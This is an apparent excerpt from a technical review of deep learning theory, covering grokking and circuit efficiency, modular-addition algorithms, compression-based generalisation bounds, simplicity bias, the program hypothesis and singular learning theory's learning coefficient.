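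On this account, grokking requires a circuit that generalises and one that memorises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. One table was correct on the training and test data, and the other only on the training data. The simulation reproduced the delay in generalisation. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

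Adding a pair to the training data does not change the efficiency of the Fourier algorithm, which already gives the right answer for that pair. A memorising circuit has to store the new pair, which takes more weight, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than generalising when there are very few examples, and less efficient when there are many. The two are equally efficient at a *critical dataset size* in between.

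The researchers tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with photographs. These networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the dataset grew, while networks that used almost only the Fourier algorithm needed the same size of weights for any dataset size. However, efficiency varied quite a lot between random starts, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the general ones.

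The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a subset of its data smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than the correct algorithm. The network should therefore switch to memorising, even though it already gets every remaining example right. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it *ungrokking*. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a narrow range of subset sizes. The position of the drop did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which the theory had also predicted, since changing that strength does not alter which circuit is more efficient. Similar drops appeared on other tasks.

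They also looked for *semi-grokking*, in which a network trained near the critical size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits and moderate accuracy on new pairs. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended that way. This is weaker evidence, because the theory was also compatible with one circuit dominating. But ungrokking is about as good a test as any explanation in this field has had, because the theory predicted the direction of the change, its sharpness and its independence from weight decay before anyone had looked for them.

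A result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with that independence. With a modulus of 53, their networks never generalised at the usual strength of weight decay, but did at five times that strength. The conflict may be only apparent, because weaker weight decay slows grokking, and the networks trained at the usual strength may not have finished grokking when training stopped.

The explanation's dependence on weight decay is a more serious problem. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regulariser, but Power and colleagues' main example of grokking used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. They also suggest that efficiency may help to resolve the random-label puzzle, since with random labels there is no general circuit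 to prefer. But the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on photographs generalised from true labels with its regularisers switched off, so weight decay cannot explain why it generalised.

### Why waves?

Efficiency can explain why a network would learn a general algorithm instead of memorising, but not why that algorithm would be built from waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves from margin maximisation, which theorists had mostly used to study generalisation.

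The *margin* on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples. Larger weights would inflate the margin, so researchers compare networks whose weights have the same norm. An earlier theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the total loss approach the largest possible margin.

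Morwani and colleagues applied this to a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes

(u[a] + v[b])² · w[c]

Here u[a] and v[b] are the neuron's weights for the two inputs, and w[c] is its contribution to the score of answer c. Squaring the sum produces the term 2u[a]v[b], which supplies the products needed for the trigonometric identities.

They proved that if P is a prime above 2 and there are at least 4(P − 1) neurons, then in every network with the maximum margin, each neuron's u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the starting angles of u and v add up to that of w. Each of the (P − 1)/2 frequencies also appears in at least one neuron of such a network.

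The main step of the proof shows that a neuron's margin, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, is largest when the neuron uses a single frequency. This average margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The sum of the squared strengths is fixed. If two frequencies share this total equally, every strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product of three falls by a factor of about 2.8, and the two products together come to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

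This is a derivation of a mechanism from a principle about training, and networks trained under these conditions had weights that closely matched the derived mechanism. The same kind of network can also fit all the data without clean waves, but those solutions have smaller margins.

The assumptions are restrictive, however. The network has no attention and squares its inputs, and the theorem describes the best solution without proving that gradient descent reaches it. The penalty also adds up the cubes of the neurons' norms, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so this penalty is the same whether an output is spread over many neurons or concentrated in one. For the same output, ordinary weight decay penalises a few large neurons less than many small ones. This may partly explain why the theorem requires all 56 frequencies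 for a modulus of 113, whereas Nanda and colleagues found five.

The training data in the theorem also include all P² pairs, which leaves no new pairs to generalise to. The theorem therefore explains where the waves come from, but doesn't show that they would appear when 70% of the pairs are missing from the training data.

### The order in which waves appear

More recent theory follows the training process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose weights start very close to zero. At first every neuron is *dormant*, with weights too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. The first to grow to a noticeable size becomes *active*, and the active neurons quickly adjust together to reduce the loss. This changes the error, so the remaining dormant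 neurons turn towards a different pattern. As this repeats, the loss falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches.

For modular addition, they replaced the single switch per number with a fixed pattern of P values, shifted by one place for each successive number. This pattern is a sum of waves, and they showed that the network learns the waves one at a time, strongest first. In an experiment with a modulus of 20, the pattern contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The minimum wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight times as long.

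With one-hot encoding, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no order among them. Nanda and colleagues used this encoding, and their key frequencies changed from one random initialisation to the next, as one would expect if chance selected them.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from addition to any finite *group*, which is a set of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the moves of a Rubik's cube. The operations can be represented by matrices that multiply in the same way as the operations combine. The smallest building blocks of these representations are called *irreducible*, and for modular addition they correspond to the frequencies. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had already reported that networks trained on other groups multiply matrices of this kind, and Morwani and colleagues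 proved a version of their theorem for some of those groups. Marchetti and colleagues showed that a two-layer network learns the irreducible representations one at a time, with a bias towards those with small matrices. The bias grows with the length of the sequence and is slight when the network combines only two operations, which may be why earlier experiments had trouble detecting it.

They also found that two-layer networks need too many neurons to be practical for long sequences. The two-layer solution needs 336 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113 and, by the same formula, 315,392 to add ten. Networks that combine the numbers step by step avoid this growth. The researchers showed that such solutions exist, but they have only partial evidence that training finds them. As in the 2025 paper, the training data contain every possible input.

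Two other papers from 2026 look more closely at how the waves emerge. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* writes a neuron's weights as a sum of waves and derives the gradient for each. Apart from an error term, the gradient pushes the output weights towards waves whose starting angles are twice those of the input weights. This agrees with the margin theorem's rule about angles when both inputs share the same weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that starting with the weights written as waves assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. Its alternative is to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data. The objection seems right, because gradient descent does not have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition.

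### Clocks and pizzas

Training can produce different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers on addition modulo 59 and found at least two algorithms that use circles.

They called the algorithm described above the *clock*. The *pizza* algorithm also begins by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding the slice of pizza under a piece of topping. At a single frequency, the pizza's score is

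|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is smaller when a and b are far apart on the circle, which lowers the network's confidence in its answer. With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the first factor is 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers. Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

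This difference lets researchers tell the two apart. Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in a network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have thought 75% was a good fit.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. In experiments that varied the strength of attention continuously from fixed to normal, networks switched sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength.

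Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. Some embeddings lay along a line or a twisted curve. The measure is strict, so a few of these may be imperfect circles, but the researchers did not explain the algorithms behind them. Nanda and colleagues reported that every network they had trained successfully with weight decay used some version of the Fourier algorithm, but they tested a much narrower range of architectures.

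Modular addition therefore supports the premise that a network's successes have a compact cause, at least for the networks that people have understood. But the cause can differ between networks that solve the task. To explain the difference, a theory would have to account for attention and width as well as predict waves, since both the clock and the pizza use waves.

### A small and exact task

Grokking and the Fourier algorithm can each occur without the other. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no circuits in the usual sense. A delay in generalisation therefore doesn't prove that a network has switched from one algorithm to another. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or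 more of the pairs, the networks generalised at once and still used the Fourier algorithm.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for mechanistic explanation. It has a short rule that is right on every input, the rule rests on mathematics that the researchers already knew, and they can check all 12,769 input pairs. Power and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which also has a short formula, but the networks failed to generalise within the training budget even with 95% of the table. A rule with a short formula may therefore not be easy for gradient descent to find, which is a difficulty for any theory that measures simplicity by program length.

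The circuit-efficiency explanation also assumes only two kinds of solution, one quick to learn and inefficient, the other slow to learn and efficient. But Varma and colleagues expect a language model's circuits to vary widely in both learning speed and efficiency, because the model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else at the same time. They also point out that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit can fit all the training data.

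## Generalisation as compression, and the hypothesis that networks learn programs

The circuit-efficiency account of grokking measures the simplicity of a solution by the size of its weights. An older approach measures it by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed code. A model with a short description that fits a large number of examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, so a theorem can bound its error on new data.

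### A guarantee for short descriptions

Suppose we choose a code for models before seeing any data, and training then produces a model that takes K bits to write down. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Error means the fraction of wrong answers, and the new data come from the same source as the training data. The square root is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which grows with the length of the description and shrinks with more training examples. δ is the risk we accept of drawing an unrepresentative training set, on which the inequality may fail. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

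| Description length K | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.01 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 1,649,402 bits | 3.38 |

The last row allows one bit per weight of the small Inception network in the random-label experiment. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 3.38 rules out no error rate, and researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. The choice of δ has little effect on the limit. At 10,000 bits, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.2633 to 0.2635.

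Wilson gives a short proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of a single model chosen in advance falls below its true error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, and a search through many models may find one whose training error is low by chance, just as we should expect about one in 1,024 coins to land heads ten times in a row. The proof therefore divides the total allowed probability of failure, δ, among all possible models and gives a model of K bits the share δ·2^(−K). These shares add up to at most δ if no description in the code is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to the model's share and solving for t gives the square root above.

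For the even-number problem with its 800 training numbers, we can use a code whose first bit marks either a rule or a table. A rule needs two more bits to pick a decimal place and ten to label the ten digits, so the last-digit rule takes 13 bits, and the limit on its error is about 9%. A table that lists all 800 labels takes at least 801 bits, which gives a limit of 59%, higher than the 50% error expected from guessing.

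The shortest possible description of a model is the shortest program that produces it, and the length of that program is the model's *Kolmogorov complexity*. No algorithm can compute this in general, but any compressed file that stores the model gives an upper bound, which is enough for the theorem. In practice, one trains a network, compresses it, and puts the file size into the formula, with a small correction for marking where the file ends. The compression scheme need not resemble anything in the training process, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser.

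PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the idea from one model to a distribution Q over models. They replace K with the *KL divergence* from P to Q, which measures how far Q departs from P, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. If 1,024 settings of the weights work equally well and have descriptions of the same length, we can pick one at random and leave out the ten bits needed to specify which one. A network whose weights can change a good deal without hurting its performance therefore gets a better guarantee than one whose weights need exact values.

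The theorem also gives different results for true and random labels, as any explanation of the random-label experiment must. Anyone who has the 50,000 images and a network that memorised their random labels can recover those labels, so the network's description must nearly always contain about as much information as the labels, some 166,000 bits. The limit is then greater than 1, whatever the architecture.

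### Why uniform convergence fails

The classical capacity theorems rely on *uniform convergence*, in which a single bound on the gap between training and test error holds for every model in a class at once, on nearly every training set. Rademacher complexity, one measure of capacity, is how well the class can fit random labels. A class of networks that can fit any labels therefore gets a vacuous bound, even if training never picks the networks that generalise badly.

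*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that shrinking the class to the networks that gradient descent finds on real data can fail to solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, each input contains a signal that determines its label, along with a great many values of pure noise. Gradient descent on a linear classifier produces weights that contain the signal plus a trace of the noise from every training example. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to those traces, so the signal determines the prediction and the classifier is nearly always right.

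Suppose we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone. Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original, so the altered set is just as typical a sample from the source. Yet the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong, because each trace now favours the wrong answer and outweighs the signal. Its error is near 100% on this set but near zero on the source. A uniform limit has to cover this case, so it must be close to 100 percentage points, and we learn nothing from it about the classifier's tiny gap on the data it was trained on.

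The description-length theorem allows a different limit for each model, but this example applies to it too. Its limits also hold for all models at once, and the same proof works in both directions, so the classifier's own limit must also be close to 100 points. These classifiers therefore have no short descriptions, however well they generalise, because they contain the noise of their training sets. A useful guarantee would have to be about a different classifier, with the traces of that noise removed. This helps explain why guarantees for real networks have usually been about compressed versions of them.

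### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first guarantees of this kind that language models do better than guessing. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The theorem requires independent examples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the researchers counted each document as one example. The theorem also requires a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, has none. They therefore mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction, so that no token gets a probability near zero.

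The hard part was compressing the model. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, but let training adjust only a short list of numbers. A fixed random recipe spreads that list over the weights of the attention layers and the last layer, and all other weights keep their random starting values. The code can include the recipe and the starting values in advance, so describing the trained model takes little more than the short list, rounded to a few levels.

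| Measure | Guarantee for the compressed model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right token not the model's first choice | 96.41% | 99.99% |
| Right token not among its first 100 | 58.34% | 99.80% |
| Loss, in bits per token | 12.12 | 15.62 |

Without this compression, the guaranteed loss was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing. But the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. Lotfi and colleagues also report that guarantees improve with model size, and conclude that larger models find simpler representations of the data, but their figures are weak evidence for this. The guaranteed loss was 11.95 bits per token at 458 million weights and 12.01 at 849 million, and the first-choice error showed no trend, although they tuned the larger models less thoroughly.

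In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. Because a training set has far more tokens than documents, they needed much milder compression, and they obtained non-vacuous guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes fluent text. However, these guarantees only limit the loss when the next token is redrawn after a passage already in the training data. They do not cover new documents.

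Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They considered models with the best balance of size and data for a given computing budget, about twenty training tokens per weight. In their illustration, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the generalisation gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the training loss is about 2. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14%. With the maximum gap added, this falls to about 2%, which is still about a thousand times better than guessing. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a few bits, and their loss varies less, so the bound shrinks with scale. As Finzi and colleagues point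 out, though, the actual gap is extremely small for language models that see their data about once, so most of the 1.8 nats is slack.

### What a short description leaves out

Wilson bases his case that deep learning is not mysterious on guarantees like these. His best example is an upper limit of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights, at 95% confidence. The limit comes from the training data and a compressed file, without held-out images. This is a real achievement, and it answers the complaint that enormous networks are not simple in any formal sense.

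However, this explanation is incomplete. One measures the file size after training, so the theorem takes the network's compressibility as given. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

A guarantee certifies that a short description exists, but interpretability also requires knowing what the description computes. The compressed GPT-2 reduces to a short list of numbers, each of which changes a large share of the adjustable weights at random, and nobody could read a feature or a circuit from it. The theorem also can't be used to distinguish the correct last-digit rule from the one that fails above three digits. The faulty rule takes a few more bits to describe, but it gets nearly the same guarantee for numbers below 1,000, and no guarantee covers the larger numbers on which it fails.

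*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. This is closer to what interpretability researchers look for. The measure is based on the model that, among all those that run within the limit, gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The size of that model is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the unpredictable remainder is the *time-bounded entropy*. Photographs with shuffled pixels have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple colour gradient has little of either.

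The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 4 over the first million tokens, and then stays there. The area is three million bits, which approximates the information that has moved from the data into the weights.

The limit on computing power matters because older measures that lack one give strange results. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, started from the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. Its trained network therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, as if it had learned almost nothing. A learner that lacks the computing power to work everything out from the rules has to store strategies, and epiplexity counts these. Similarly, a model that predicts Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules,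 may learn about moving shapes that are not in the rules.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on data with high epiplexity leads networks to form circuits they can reuse on other tasks. They report that epiplexity correlates with out-of-distribution performance, though high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Because epiplexity is a count of bits, interpretability researchers may be able to use it to estimate how much structure to expect in a network, but not to identify that structure.

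### Random weights already favour simple functions

One explanation for why training finds compressible solutions is that a network is biased towards simple functions before training starts. On this account, the bias comes from the network's *parameter-function map*, which maps its weights to the function it computes with them. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and colleagues developed this explanation in a series of papers from 2018 onwards.

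Random choice can favour simplicity, as an analogy with computer programs shows. If a computer is given 100 random bits and stops reading once it has a complete program, it runs a given 20-bit program whenever the first 20 bits match. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 of the possible strings run that program, while only one runs a given 100-bit program. Something similar happens in a network when many of its weights don't affect the output.

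Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives the bias on problems with binary inputs in the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is a measure of the function's complexity. With small starting weights, a is 1. With larger ones, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, where a is less than 1 and generalisation is poor. The reason is that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If the bound is close to tight, all the functions of complexity K together have a probability of about 2^((1−a)K). For a = 1 this is the same at every level of complexity, but for a = 0.9 it doubles with every ten bits, so the complex functions win by sheer numbers.

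The second half of the answer is about training. *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, an online essay by a co-author of some of these papers, presents the work as a candidate theory of generalisation. A reader's comment beneath it simplifies the idea to a model in which training acts roughly as if it drew random weights repeatedly until a draw fitted the data. If so, gradient descent adds little bias of its own, and good generalisation must come from the starting distribution. Wilson cites supporting experiments in which other researchers guessed weights at random until the loss was low enough. The resulting networks generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones.

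This fills part of the gap in Wilson's account, but it leaves much open for interpretability because P(f) is a probability over functions, and many mechanisms can compute the same function. The simple model also doesn't easily explain grokking. If training behaved like repeated guessing, it is hard to see why a network would memorise first and find the general algorithm thousands of steps later.

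Mingard finds that training approximates this kind of sampling in very wide networks, and that *feature learning*, in which a network changes its internal representations to suit the task, begins where the approximation breaks down. This is the theory's most serious difficulty, because feature learning produces the features and circuits that interpretability researchers would want the theory to explain.

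A function that a short program can compute is not always simple in the sense that the map favours. Mingard proves that, in a simplified network with discrete weights, the map is biased towards functions with a short *disjunctive normal form*, a list of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins simple tests by "and". A short loop can check whether an odd number of inputs are 1, however many inputs there are, but the shortest disjunctive normal form of this function for ten inputs has 512 conditions. Networks generalise badly on this function.

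### The program hypothesis

Some researchers go further and say that training finds a program. In January 2026, Zach Furman made the case that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple, compositional programs that explain the data. He says many people at the leading AI companies and in interpretability already hold this view but seldom write it down.

The ideal behind this is *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It starts with every possible program and gives a program of K bits the weight 2^(−K). It discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. If two programs fit the data equally well, one that is 20 bits shorter gets about a million times the weight. The method's total loss over any sequence of data exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which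 depends on the length of that predictor's program. But nobody can run the method, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an output.

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built by combining simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, are programs in this sense, and can compute anything a conventional computer can on inputs of a fixed size. A lookup table is excluded because it treats the whole input as one unit. Every network is trivially a program in the sense that a computer runs it, so the hypothesis must be that training creates a further, more meaningful program within the weights. Furman compares the architecture to a generic chip that an engineer can configure to act as many different circuits.

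The direct evidence is the Fourier algorithm for modular addition and work by Chris Olah and colleagues on a larger network that classifies images. They traced a car detector back to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and traced those back to simpler shapes. These cases show that networks can learn programs, but Furman relies on three broader puzzles to argue that they usually do.

The puzzle of *approximation* is how networks of practical size can represent the functions we want. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within ε, the number of parameters must grow at least like ε^(−d/r), where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, ten inputs require roughly ten billion parameters. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of parameters would have 3,073 digits. Since about a million weights are enough in practice, the functions that classify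 photographs must be very far from arbitrary.

Furman suggests that real tasks are special because they break down into steps. One sign of this is that depth helps most with functions built step by step. For example, a layer of two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Twenty such layers, with 40 neurons in total, can do this twenty times, producing a zigzag of 1,048,576 straight pieces. A network with a single layer of the same neurons gains at most one piece per neuron, so it would need over a million of them. The argument from approximation is good evidence that real tasks have special structure, but weaker evidence that the structure is program-like. Mathematicians construct such zigzags to show the advantage of depth, and photographs might be easy for another reason, such as varying in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

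The random-label experiment poses the puzzle of generalisation because the same network can generalise from true labels and memorise random ones. On the program hypothesis, this happens because training prefers short programs, which exist for true labels but not for random ones. Any other preference for simplicity would explain the result equally well. Wilson's Gaussian process, which is not thought to build programs, shows much the same behaviour.

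The last puzzle is *convergence*. Networks with different random starts, and even different architectures, often develop internal representations that a linear map can translate into one another. Furman's explanation is that the networks find the same small set of effective programs, though he grants that gradient descent itself may steer them there. Modular addition gives a reason for caution, since networks trained on it learned two different algorithms, the clock and the pizza, which both use circles but combine them differently.

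### Two unsolved problems

Furman is frank that the hypothesis is not yet precise, and he names two problems that stand in the way.

The first is how discrete programs can exist in continuous weights. A program either contains a step or doesn't, but a weight can change by any amount, however small. In the faulty version of the toy network, the stray +3 in the thousands place can be gradually lowered to zero. Once it is below 1, the network gets every number right, since the thousands place can no longer outweigh the units weights of +1 and −1. But at 0.5 it still adds a contribution from the thousands digit. It isn't obvious whether the faulty step is gone once the outputs are right, only once the weight reaches zero, or at some point in between. To make the hypothesis exact, someone has to define a space of programs within the space of weights. Furman hopes to find the definition in *degeneracy*,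 the existence of directions in which weights can change without changing what the network computes, and this leads to singular learning theory.

The second problem is how gradient descent could find the programs. The loss does not include program length, so it is unclear how training could favour short programs. It is also unclear how training could be so fast. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and the known ways of approximating Solomonoff induction take exponential time, while gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at its current position.

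Furman suspects that the answer lies in the parameter-function map, which is the way a network's weights determine its outputs. Common losses are simple, bowl-shaped functions of those outputs, so the difficulty must come from the map. He speculates that the map may place related programs near one another, with simple programs on the way to complex ones, so that training can build a program up in stages. There is also evidence that training can fail to find short programs. For example, Power and colleagues' networks failed to learn a short cubic formula.

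### Programs or heuristics?

A commenter who has a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory and has taught the subject saw little of substance in Furman's essay. The commenter objected that *program synthesis*, Furman's name for what training does, already refers to practical techniques for generating code from specifications or examples, including trying every program in turn. The commenter also thought the thesis empty, since every program computes a function and learning is function fitting. Furman replied that searching for programs is trivially a kind of function fitting, but that he was claiming the converse. He meant that fitting a function by gradient descent amounts to a simplicity-biased search over programs, which would be surprising if true.

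The commenter then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of the disputed term and found the thesis almost too obvious, seeing no other plausible account of what networks do than finding fairly simple solutions made of parts. The commenter expected these solutions to be about as modular as living things or artificially evolved programs, which are modular in many ways but also full of odd dependencies. The dispute over the word is minor, but the fact that the thesis could seem empty on one reading and obvious on the next points to a weakness in the hypothesis, because it is unclear what a network would have to look like for it to be false.

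The same weakness affects the reply to another objection, that researchers seldom find clean circuits in large models. Furman points to a study in which neuroscientists' methods failed to explain a microprocessor running old Atari games. The chip was running programs, but the investigators looked at single transistors, and one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. Networks might likewise run programs that today's methods miss because they examine the wrong level. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes messy results as proof that there is no program, but it isn't evidence that there is one. We know that the chip runs programs because people wrote them, and we have no such independent knowledge about a language model.

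Arithmetic offers a better test, because we know several algorithms that would solve it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) located the parts of several language models that matter for simple sums and examined the neurons one by one. They found a large collection of rules of thumb. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit that pattern. For 23 + 45, one neuron might raise the scores of answers in the sixties and another those of answers ending in 8, so that only 68 is raised by both. The researchers concluded that an unordered combination of such rules produces most of the models' correct answers, and that it is already the main source of accuracy early in training.

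Later work found more order in how language models add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a version of Claude uses two paths for addition, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly.

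These results need not conflict, since a neuron that reads a position on a circle would respond to a pattern in the numbers and could look like a rule of thumb when examined alone. But the 2024 study and the helix study both included GPT-J, an openly available model, which was described as a bag of heuristics in the first and as using trigonometry in the second. The identifiability problem therefore also arises in a working language model.

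The heuristics also make it harder to distinguish programs from other solutions, as the program hypothesis requires. A vote among many small rules arguably counts as a program by Furman's definition, because it is made of simple parts with few inputs. But it is much less compact than the Fourier algorithm, and each rule helps with only some of the sums. If large models mostly work like this, researchers can find and describe the causes of their successes, but a single skill may have thousands of causes.

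## Singular learning theory: complexity measured by the geometry of the loss

Furman hopes to find programs inside continuous weights by studying their degeneracy. Singular learning theory is the mathematics of degeneracy in statistical models. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it starting around 2000 and set it out in a 2009 book. In this theory, a solution is simple if its weights have a lot of room to move before the loss rises.

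### Degeneracy

Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5) all compute 6x, and they lie on a curve along which the output stays the same. If the right function is zero, either weight can be zero while the other has any value, so the solutions form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. Crossing points like this are *singularities*, which give the theory its name.

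The toy network for even numbers has a less interesting kind of degeneracy. Its ten weights for the thousands place can take any value without affecting the training loss.

Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, like a bowl. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls every other model *singular*, and neural networks are a prime example.

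### The learning coefficient

To measure the room around a solution, choose a small tolerance ε and find the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. This volume shrinks as ε does. Watanabe showed that for small ε it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, c is a constant, and the *multiplicity* m is a whole number. Often m is 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance gets stricter.

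With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The loss w₁²w₂² is that of the two-weight network when the right function is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a cross around the two axes, with area

4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

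The √ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2.

| Loss | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 (m = 2) |

In the simplest cases, a direction in which the loss grows like w² adds 1/2 to λ, a flatter direction in which it grows like w⁴ adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A regular model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, and degeneracy lowers λ. When m is 1, Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of precision the weights need to halve an already small error.

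The learning coefficient λ has an advantage over the weight norm, which the circuit-efficiency account of grokking uses to measure simplicity. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. The weights (2, 3) and (12, 0.5), which compute the same function, therefore have the same λ, even though their norms are 3.6 and 12.

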